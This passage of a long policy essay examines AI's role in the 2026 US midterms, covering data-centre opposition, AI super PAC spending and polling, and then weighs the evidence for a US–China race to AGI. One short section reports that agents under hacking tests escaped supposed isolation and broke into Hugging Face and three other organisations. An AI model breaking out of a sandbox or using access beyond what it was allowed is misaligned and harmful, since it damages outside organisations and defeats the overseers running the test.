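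The reasons people gave for opposing data centres had little to do with the warnings of 2023. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres and invited them to explain their views in their own words. Sixty-five percent opposed having one in their community. Environmental damage was the most common reason, at 28 percent, followed by quality of life at 15 percent. Thirteen percent expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry, and 10 percent mentioned utility costs. Frontier AI was becoming a political issue largely because of the buildings it needed, and many opponents might have objected as strongly to a warehouse with the same noise and water use.

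Fear of job loss was also growing. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27 percent of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. A larger share, nearly eight in ten adults in the Bentley-Gallup survey, expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade.

Political professionals still doubted that any of this would decide votes. In an April survey of senior congressional staff published by Punchbowl News (2026), only 6 percent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues. When the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters in June to choose the country's biggest issue from a list, 1 percent chose AI. Most Americans disliked data centres, but other issues mattered more to them.

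### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

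These incidents were a concrete example of the dangers people had warned about in 2023. The AI companies and outside evaluators who investigated the break-ins brought them to public attention, and by September heads of leading laboratories were calling for slower development. In October, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that 64 percent of adults in an Associated Press-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to protect workers.

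It is hard to say how much of this concern came from the break-ins, because Americans were already turning against AI and a single poll can't show a change. Respondents can also call human control important without weighing it against other issues. The share of voters who put AI above every other issue is a stricter measure, and it remained tiny after July.

### Leading the Future against Public First

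Two networks of super PACs entered the 2026 elections with money from people in the AI industry. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans.

OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive funded opposite sides of the argument over AI regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge,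 2026), an analysis of federal election filings for The Intercept, reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First's network, on condition that the money not be used on elections.

The networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 on behalf of the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake raised a very large fund, used it against candidates who favoured strict regulation, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Such a fund can influence even politicians it spends nothing on, if they believe they will lose their seats for opposing the industry.

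Leading the Future made an example of Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI safety. In June 2026 Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Sledge calculated that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, more than two-fifths of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Stan gives slightly higher figures, reporting that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

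Bores came second to Micah Lasher. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a report for Politico, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) wrote that "Big Tech's coffers" had buried him. That account leaves out Public First, which by Stan's count spent nearly twice as much to help Bores as Leading the Future spent to stop him. Leading the Future kept one opponent out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted stronger rules.

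Elsewhere the networks supported candidates with better prospects. A Public First group spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a primary challenge, and Leading the Future spent over $300,000 on Jared Moskowitz of Florida. Both won again in November.

### The retreat before November

The networks spent far less on the general election. According to Sledge, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It had started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

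Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres. A candidate in a close race might well have refused the companies' help or been hurt by it. But donors can also have good reason to spend on safe seats, because helping a candidate who is sure to win earns goodwill at little risk. The filings show only where the money went, so the motive remains uncertain.

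South Carolina was the main exception. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million there on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a state that Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White, which Stan cites. Several of their donors spent much more through other groups. Andreessen and Horowitz together gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and Elon Musk gave more than $400 million across the country. These donors also care about taxes, cryptocurrency and other issues, so their total donations are a poor measure of spending on AI policy.

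The AI networks Public First and Leading the Future were spending money because of AI, but Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that their television and digital ads "largely avoided" the subject. Smaller groups campaigned on it openly. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, ran ads about candidates' positions on AI in four states.

Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $4 million attacking four House Republicans who had voted in 2025 to block state AI laws. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group's own polling found voters in those districts were more concerned about that vote than about data centres. The group had an interest in this result because it was about to run ads on the subject. Two of the four Republicans, Derrick Van Orden in Wisconsin and Rob Bresnahan in Pennsylvania,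 lost their seats.

### The results and the local ballots

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican senator Jon Husted by 50 percent to 45, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). Brown had attacked Husted over data centres, and environmental groups blamed Husted's vote to give their developers tax breaks. Earlier in the year, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that data centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

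The issue also forced politicians in Texas to reverse their positions. Governor Greg Abbott said in 2025 that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed in name only, promised a real one, and won the election. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, also changed his position on data centres and lost the race for the Senate.

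Voters approved restrictions in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures related to data centres. This is strong evidence of support for restrictions in those places, though the measures varied greatly. One in Maine imposed a 180-day halt, one in Kansas prohibited a type of battery storage, and others changed zoning or approval procedures. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. But the national surveys also found majorities against local data centres, so opinion in Ohio was not unusual, although the state voted on the issue unusually often.

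In the closest races, most Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats won nearly everywhere that year, so most Republicans in close races would have lost with or without AI money.

### Was it an "AI election"?

Several journalists thought AI had become an election issue in the 2026 midterms. *TIME* used the phrase "AI's First Big Election" in the headline of its account, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). The main statistical support for that label is an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called AI "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called it a "major" factor. The often-quoted figure of 56 percent combines the two groups.

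Reports differ on what the voters were rating. Nazzaro and Frazin say data centres, while the Cato Institute, giving state results on the same scale, says "AI and data centers". According to an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), about a quarter of voters called AI crucial. Voters most likely rated AI and data centres as one item, so the 56 percent would include both people who feared superintelligence and people who feared higher water bills. The news organisations also appear to have shared a survey, since ABC listed about 79,500 respondents and the Associated Press about 80,000 on election night. Their similar figures are therefore probably not independent findings.

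The form of the question matters even more. Voters rated each issue separately, so they could call every issue on the list a major factor, and about nine in ten said the cost of living was one. When pollsters asked people to choose a single issue, or to name one without a list, hardly anyone mentioned AI. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters an open-ended question about which issue they most wanted local candidates for Congress to discuss. Twenty-nine percent gave an economic answer, and fewer than 4 percent named AI.

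Gallup used a third method in October, asking 1,057 registered voters how important each of 11 issues was to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*, 50 percent called the economy extremely important and 29 percent said the same of climate change, which ranked last. AI and data centres ranked tenth.

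| Poll in 2026 | What voters did | Result for AI | Result for a leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June | Chose the country's biggest issue from a list | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Pew Research Center, July | Named a topic for candidates in their own words | Below 4% | Economy, 29% |
| *New York Times*/Siena, October, cited by the Cato Institute | Gave the most important issue in their vote | Below 1% | |
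| Gallup, October | Rated 11 issues separately | Tenth of 11 | Economy, 50% "extremely important" |
| Exit poll, November | Rated issues separately | 56% "crucial" or "major" | Cost of living, about 90% "crucial" or "major" |

These results are compatible because many voters took AI into account, but very few put it first. One poll, conducted by Emerson in September, ranked the issue higher, placing AI regulation immediately after immigration and petrol prices among important issues, according to UA.News' *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors*. A ranking depends heavily on which issues a pollster offers, and the other polls don't support such a high position.

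People who think AI's role is overstated have a good alternative explanation of the result, which is that voters were unhappy with inflation and with Trump. Consumer prices had risen 3.7 percent in a year, the war with Iran had pushed up energy costs, and about two-thirds of voters blamed Trump's policies for inflation. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters said they had voted partly to express opposition to him. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on the president and explained the Democratic victory without mentioning AI.

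Survey researchers reported in Talking Points Memo that opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 percent to 25. The link remained after they accounted for party, ideology and demographics. Support for the candidate could still have come first, because someone who likes a Democratic candidate may adopt that candidate's view of data centres. Opposition also often did not change how people voted. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans also opposed having a new data centre in their area, yet they voted mainly for Republicans.

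Data centres probably helped Democrats in some places, especially where people were already angry about electricity bills. There the issue was hard to separate from the cost of living, which nearly everyone cared about, so a survey that makes people choose between "AI" and "the economy" may understate the effect of data centres. Even so, the evidence does not support calling 2026 an election about AI, let alone one about frontier models and their dangers.

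### Did voters hear about China?

Trump used the race argument during the campaign to oppose a slowdown, saying it would give China an advantage. There is little sign that the argument helped his party. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Politico that "beat China" had failed to "resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Her remark is more credible because she was criticizing her own party's message. But lobbyists and strategists often blame the message after a defeat, and Joynes offered no test of what voters would have thought without it.

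The argument also addressed a concern that few voters had raised. A resident worried about her well or her electricity bill learns nothing useful from hearing that China is building data centres too. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who took part in the Associated Press-NORC poll, rejected the reasoning, which she summarised as "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Slightly fewer than half of adults in that poll thought competing with China was a highly important goal for the government's AI policy.

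Nobody has published a count of how often campaign ads mentioned China in connection with AI. The largest AI networks mostly avoided mentioning AI in their ads, so voters probably heard the race argument more from the president and the news than from the groups with the most money to spread it. Data centres, jobs and wealthy technology executives are far more prominent than the race argument in accounts of the campaign.

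### Which theory of attention fits?

Downs's issue-attention cycle describes the years from 2022 to 2025 fairly well. Specialists worried before the public did, ChatGPT and the two statements caused a sudden rise in concern, and then concern declined. The testing institutes announced around the Bletchley summit survived the decline, as Downs would have expected.

The cycle is less helpful for explaining 2026, because it suits problems that few people suffer from directly, whereas people get electricity bills every month. The data-centre backlash also had no single dramatic beginning. It grew through local disputes in many states, and candidates took up the issue after others had won with it.

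The July break-ins drew the attention of executives and politicians, as a focusing event would, but they did not noticeably raise AI's place among voters' priorities. In June, 1 percent called AI the biggest issue, and in October, under 1 percent called it the most important issue in their vote. The questions differed slightly, so the comparison could have missed a small change, but not a large one. Three Mile Island frightened people who lived near reactors, but an attack on the servers of a company few had heard of gave voters less reason to think they might be affected next.

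Kingdon's theory of three streams fits the later period best. Voters recognised electricity bills and data centres as a problem. Proposals were ready, from local building bans to the RAISE Act, and an unpopular president and a close contest for Congress gave Democrats a reason to use them. Advocates of AI safety behaved like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, attaching their cause to the problem that had gained voters' attention. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said after the vote that data centres represented people's fear of being replaced by AI. Brad Carson, one of the leaders of Public First, treated the results as proof that AI safety resonates with voters.

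People who want frontier models tested for dangerous behaviour may find that the political opportunity suits other policies better. A county ban on data centres does not require companies to test their models, and they can build elsewhere. Federal testing rules would still need the agreement of a White House that favours light regulation. The Cato Institute, which opposes most new AI rules, expects Congress to stall and the states to act instead. State legislators had already introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions.

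## Is there a race between the United States and China, and to what?

When Donald Trump told voters in 2026 that a slowdown would give China an advantage, he was assuming that Chinese developers were close behind, that they were pursuing the same goal, and that it would matter who reached it first. Researchers can test the first assumption with measurements. The other two depend on interpretations of Chinese policy and expectations about AI systems that don't exist yet.

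### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best measurements compare types of model, not countries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters, by an average of four months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, too close to the new one to show that the gap is growing.

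This comparison can stand in for one between countries because Chinese companies such as Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Moonshot now make the leading open-weight models, while American companies make the leading closed ones. It is an imperfect substitute because ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, keeps the model behind its chatbot Doubao closed, so the best Chinese model may be better than the best open one. American laboratories also hold back some models, so a comparison of published models can miss a company's lead. Anthropic, for example, at first gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills.

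The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of visual reasoning using photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. At that rate, Epoch's four-month gap would become seven or eight months. But the post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies to run the Chinese models, and some hosts may run them badly.

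Chinese AI models can trail American ones by only a few months and still score well below the best of them. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a tracker on a personal website, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, scored 51 in June on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. An American model, GPT-5.4, had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 matched it, however, another American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had reached 60, nine points higher.

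In a 2026 essay published by Asia Society, Alvin Graylin estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. Graylin is a technology executive who has worked with both countries' industries for 35 years, but his essay does not name the tests behind these figures, so they deserve less weight than Epoch's.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
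|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Open and closed models, many tests | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, many tests | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the first closed model to match its score | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
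| Asia Society, 2026 | American and Chinese models | 2–3 months |

The chip analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other long tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. In their view, it was still fair in January 2025 to object that DeepSeek's R1 had good test scores but wasn't useful for work. Graylin adds that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. This ranking reflects price as well as quality, because Chinese models cost about a tenth as much and OpenRouter users can easily switch to a cheaper model.

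On the published evidence, Chinese developers are two to eight months behind American laboratories. The argument that the United States must hurry therefore can't be dismissed on the ground that China is years away. The gap is also too small to support the claim that years of export controls have given American laboratories a comfortable lead in the models themselves.

### Chips, money and electricity

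The gap in resources is much wider. Graylin puts American technology companies' AI investment at more than $800 billion a year for 2025 to 2027, and describes China's building programme as a fraction of that. His figure is too high for 2025, when Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together invested about $410 billion, according to figures compiled by the *Financial Times*. It is closer to the roughly $725 billion they planned to invest in 2026.

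Transformer makes the same point by comparing Zhipu, which raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, with OpenAI, which has received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. This comparison slightly overstates the American advantage, since Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for AI out of their other businesses. China's state-owned banks can also lend huge sums. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of a trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, for AI and robotics. But loans spread across an industry are very different from one laboratory's budget for training a frontier model.

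Graylin estimates that Chinese chips are one to two generations behind the most advanced Western ones. Most Chinese models are still designed to run on chips from the American company Nvidia. Yet after the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government made companies seek approval before buying them. Remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, suggested that none had been sold by the spring of 2026.

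A government that expected AGI within two years and thought the winner would rule the world would have a strong reason to buy American chips when offered them. Beijing seems to care more about ending its dependence on American suppliers, which makes sense for a contest that lasts decades. Its reluctance to buy could also be a bargaining tactic, or reflect a judgement that smuggled and rented chips are enough for now.

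China's strengths would also take time to have their full effect. Graylin notes that China builds more new electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined and accounts for 54 percent of industrial robot installations. American chips and money matter most if AI competition is decided in the next two years, but electricity and manufacturing may matter more if it depends on running AI cheaply in millions of factories and offices through the 2030s.

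### What does the Chinese government want from AI?

China's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, but it did not describe a race to AGI. Later documents are mainly about putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive statement of AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It is modelled on the 2015 Internet+ initiative and is meant to spread AI across industries. Its most urgent purposes are to raise economic growth and cope with an ageing, shrinking population.

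The 15th Five-Year Plan, which followed in March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". According to Transformer, this suggests that the government has not committed to any particular approach, and "explore" is cautious compared with the firm targets of 2017. Still, a five-year plan is the Chinese state's most authoritative economic document, so the line shows some official interest, though far less than a national project would.

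The phrase Chinese researchers use to translate "AGI", 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), is more ambiguous than the English term. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means roughly "general-purpose". In English, "general intelligence" suggests a mind with the breadth of a human one. The Chinese phrase can mean that too, but it can also mean a versatile system that works in many industries. An American who reads "China will explore paths to AGI" may picture a machine that replaces scientists, when the officials who drafted the line may have had in mind a model that serves hospitals as well as factories. Because the phrase can have either meaning, it also can't prove that China lacks ambition.

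Other official language fits the more modest reading. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, compared AI in the *People's Daily* to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. These inventions made countries rich and strong over many decades, but no single country won a race for them. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead.

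Chinese officials still worry about falling behind. A 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk traces a slogan that Chinese leaders have repeated for decades, "those who fall behind get beaten". Stalin said it in 1931, and Mao Zedong adapted it in 1956. Chinese schools teach the history behind it, in which the Qing dynasty closed the country, missed the industrial revolution and was humiliated by Europe and Japan. The lesson is that a nation keeps its independence only by developing. Someone who believes this will compete hard in every important technology, whether or not they have a theory about superintelligence.

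Beijing's actions are better evidence of its aims than its statements are. A serious state-led effort to build AGI would have to centralise computing power, and Transformer reports no concerted move by the government to do so. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 essay by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke, likewise found no sign of a large state investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project. The two wrote in The Wire China that most of the government's influential advisers saw today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it.

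The public record contains more evidence that China is trying to use AI everywhere than that it is trying to reach AGI first. A government that planned to win a race to superintelligence might keep the plan secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, and talk about hospitals and factories in public. But a secret project would need large data centres, a lot of electricity and many of the country's best researchers, which are difficult to hide from satellites and from competitors trying to hire the same people. American intelligence agencies may know more than outside researchers do.

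### What do Chinese companies want?

Several Chinese companies have stated bigger ambitions than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists Alibaba and Meta among established companies that aim for superintelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

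These statements are strong evidence that AGI is not purely an American preoccupation, but weaker evidence that the Chinese state is pursuing it. Graylin describes many companies with different businesses competing for survival. Z.ai earns most of its revenue from systems installed on customers' premises, while MiniMax earns about 70 percent from selling access to its models abroad. He believes neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous. But he accepts that the Chinese state can direct these companies when it sees a critical national interest, as when it pressed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. A company's pursuit of AGI could therefore become a national project faster in China than in the United States.

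Chinese researchers also disagree more about how to build AGI. The dominant view in Silicon Valley is that AGI will come from training language models with more and more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, both argue that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, gave a more practical explanation to the publication Transformer, saying that laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money would be foolish to rely entirely on scale. If so, Chinese laboratories' aims may depend partly on export controls, and could change if chips became plentiful.

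### Is there a finish line?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that being first would bring little benefit, whatever China wants. They say the space race had a clear end, when Americans planted a flag on the Moon, but military AI has no equivalent because each side keeps adding capabilities and the other keeps copying them. In their view, one side could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think officials who mean this when they talk about winning should say so.

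They then argue that a country which speeds up often pulls its rival along. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the first of its models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release told everyone that the approach worked, and competitors stopped wondering whether to try it. DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach, four months later. Knowledge has leaked in other ways too:

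- Google published the design on which modern language models rest, the transformer, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.
- DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight model Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it.
- Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

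Graylin disputes that Chinese progress comes mainly from copying. Researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and he says that nearly all laboratories distil each other's models. The argument about leaks still holds, because a lead is even harder to keep if knowledge flows in both directions.

Arbel and Tokson think an economic lead would also be short-lived, because customers switch easily between models and the top laboratory changes almost monthly. They admit there are strong arguments on both sides. The best evidence against them is Anthropic's revenue, which Cloutier and colleagues put at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026. Chinese models cost far less, so many customers are clearly willing to pay for a lead of a few months.

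In some technologies the leaders did stay ahead, which makes the argument harder to defend. Extreme ultraviolet lithography prints the finest patterns on chips, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines. American stealth aircraft had no equal for decades. Arbel and Tokson reply that such leads rest on factories, vast investment and skills that people learn only on the job, whereas AI advances spread through papers, online access and researchers who change jobs. They add that o1 shifted the contest from computing power, where America was strong, to algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate.

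That reply is only partly convincing. Models like o1 do more calculation for each answer, so good algorithms haven't made chips unimportant. The reply does show that a lasting lead in chips need not produce a lasting lead in AI. By Graylin's figures, the gap between models shrank by most of a year while the United States was tightening its controls. Supporters of the controls can answer that the gap might otherwise have closed, and that the controls' effects grow as each generation of models needs more computing power. Both claims are plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

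### Could AI that improves itself create a finish line?

A more serious reply is that an intelligence explosion could turn even a small lead into one that nobody can close. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the argument that this explosion would begin once AI systems do most AI research, because human researchers would then no longer limit the speed of that research.

Even a short lead could give one country a large technological advantage if AI takes over AI research. Suppose the leader reaches that point four months before the follower, and progress then becomes ten times as fast, about the rate Aschenbrenner expected in "Situational Awareness". By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old speed, roughly the time between GPT-4 and the models of July 2026. The follower is still only four months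 behind, but during those months its opponent has far better technology.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would accelerate like this. In most technologies, each improvement takes more resources than the last. Language models have followed this pattern, since developers have had to multiply computing power to get equal steps in performance. Even with better software, progress would soon be limited by the supply of chips, factories and electricity, where China may have the advantage. They argue that competitors would catch up once their own systems started to improve themselves, unless self-improvement brought exponential returns.

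Believers answer that AI could design better chips and help to build them faster. Power stations would still take time to build, so an unlimited explosion seems unlikely. But a burst of a few months might be enough, and limits on electricity don't rule that out. The leaks that Arbel and Tokson describe would also be smaller at the decisive moment if the leader kept its best system for its own research. Competitors can't distil a model they can't access, or learn from one that hasn't been released. They would have to rely on spies and hiring, and Arbel and Tokson point out that American laboratories' defences against state-sponsored hackers are often inadequate.

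Some people in the industry have predicted a point of no return. In a pitch to investors, Anthropic wrote that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The lags measured in 2026 do not support this so far, although the prediction was about the period after those models. Rendall and colleagues think AI may already be in the early stages of self-improvement, because AI agents now do so much of the programming at AI companies.

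Even a large lead in AI might not give a country control over a nuclear-armed rival. Arbel and Tokson write that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that hackers could reach. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find submarines or build a perfect missile shield. Leaders might still act rashly in a crisis because they fear a first strike.

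In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks those who want to race what America would do next if it got AGI a year or two before China. Letting China catch up would waste the lead. Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal once it was clear that America would win. China would accept limits on the technology in return for a share of its benefits and a promise of non-interference. For this to work, Chinese leaders would have to recognise that they had lost and then trust America. The race therefore has a finish line only if AI rapidly improves itself, the leader can keep this secret, and the leader has a workable plan for using the advantage.

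### Who is racing?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described the race between the United States and China as a story. As quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he wrote that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and that in practice it is mainly American companies that are racing each other to AGI. In his account, China serves as a threat the companies can point to. However, in their essay for The Wire China, he and Loke called competition between the two countries inevitable for now.

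He also took a decisive lead more seriously than the title suggests. He thought it plausible that AI could eventually reach a stage where the leader keeps its advantage indefinitely and turns it into lasting global power. He claimed that China had not entered a race for such a lead, which could be true even if one is possible.

There is good evidence that American companies are racing each other. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and another between the two superpowers, in which only money and physical limits hold anyone back. The companies would have reason to hurry even without Chinese competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) mathematically models firms that compete to reach AGI when success might also bring catastrophe. In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from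 achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but in larger markets firms race even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

Joining the race can still be rational, because a firm that stays out gives up its chance of the prize but still faces much of the danger, since a competitor could cause the catastrophe. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. The model can't establish which is true of the real market. It does show that companies can race without a foreign enemy, and that a treaty with China would not by itself end the race among them.

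Even so, Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim needs some updating. The money in the race to AGI is still overwhelmingly American, but Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are a few months behind in results, and several of them have announced AGI as their goal. The race is now better described as one among companies, with the richest and most advanced in the United States and serious competitors in China.

### The case that the states are rivals too

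Many specialists think the dispute over AGI misses the main point. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States and China want the world organised in different ways, and that each needs power to achieve this. AI increases a state's power, so the two countries compete over it. On this view, the rivalry comes from politics. It does not depend on whether Beijing has an explicit AGI programme, and it would survive any change in the technology. Dodge and Hochberg point to China's military build-up and its planning for an invasion of Taiwan as signs of what China wants that power for.

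This is a strong argument that a rivalry exists. It also explains why Chinese leaders who think of AI as a kind of electricity would still hate to depend on America for it. Dodge and Hochberg are less persuasive about China's specific intentions. They assert that Beijing wants international rules on AI because it intends to break them. Their main evidence is China's trade record and German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. This history gives reason for suspicion, but it isn't direct evidence of what China would do about AI. They also think China is behind in both models and hardware, which is the ordinary reason for wanting the leader to slow down.

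Chinese leadership in AI could also do harm without giving China a decisive advantage. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) points out that developers build values into AI systems. Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", which in practice means the Communist Party's view of history and politics. Chinese companies are trying out AI for surveillance, censorship and predicting dissent. "Smart city" systems that include such surveillance are spreading in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and so are cheap Chinese models. If a country builds its schools and public offices on those models, its people might get evasive answers about Taiwan or the 1989 Tiananmen massacre for years, and its government might find it easier to watch them.

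Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove some of the censorship, but most will not, so the developer's choices still matter. Drexel notes that American companies helped build China's surveillance industry, and he thinks some American AI products weaken democracy. His argument is still a good reason for people outside China to prefer that China not supply most of the world's AI. It is a much weaker reason for racing to build AGI. Drexel considers it unlikely that either side will gain enough of a lead to spread its values unchallenged, and he thinks Washington's fixation on such a lead has distracted it from the contest over values.

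Others expect the two countries to compete for the frontier itself. In *The Great AI Game*, a study for the Austrian defence ministry, Späth (2026) argues that most countries can manage without frontier models of their own. For the United States and China, however, he considers the contest "genuinely first-past-the-post", because the best models, the most computing power and the best researchers help decide which of them dominates the world. Yet he describes a "rubber-band" effect, in which open-weight models catch up with the frontier within months. As long as that continues, the winner's lead will last only a few months. Späth says the effect holds only for now, since companies are trying harder to stop others from copying their models.

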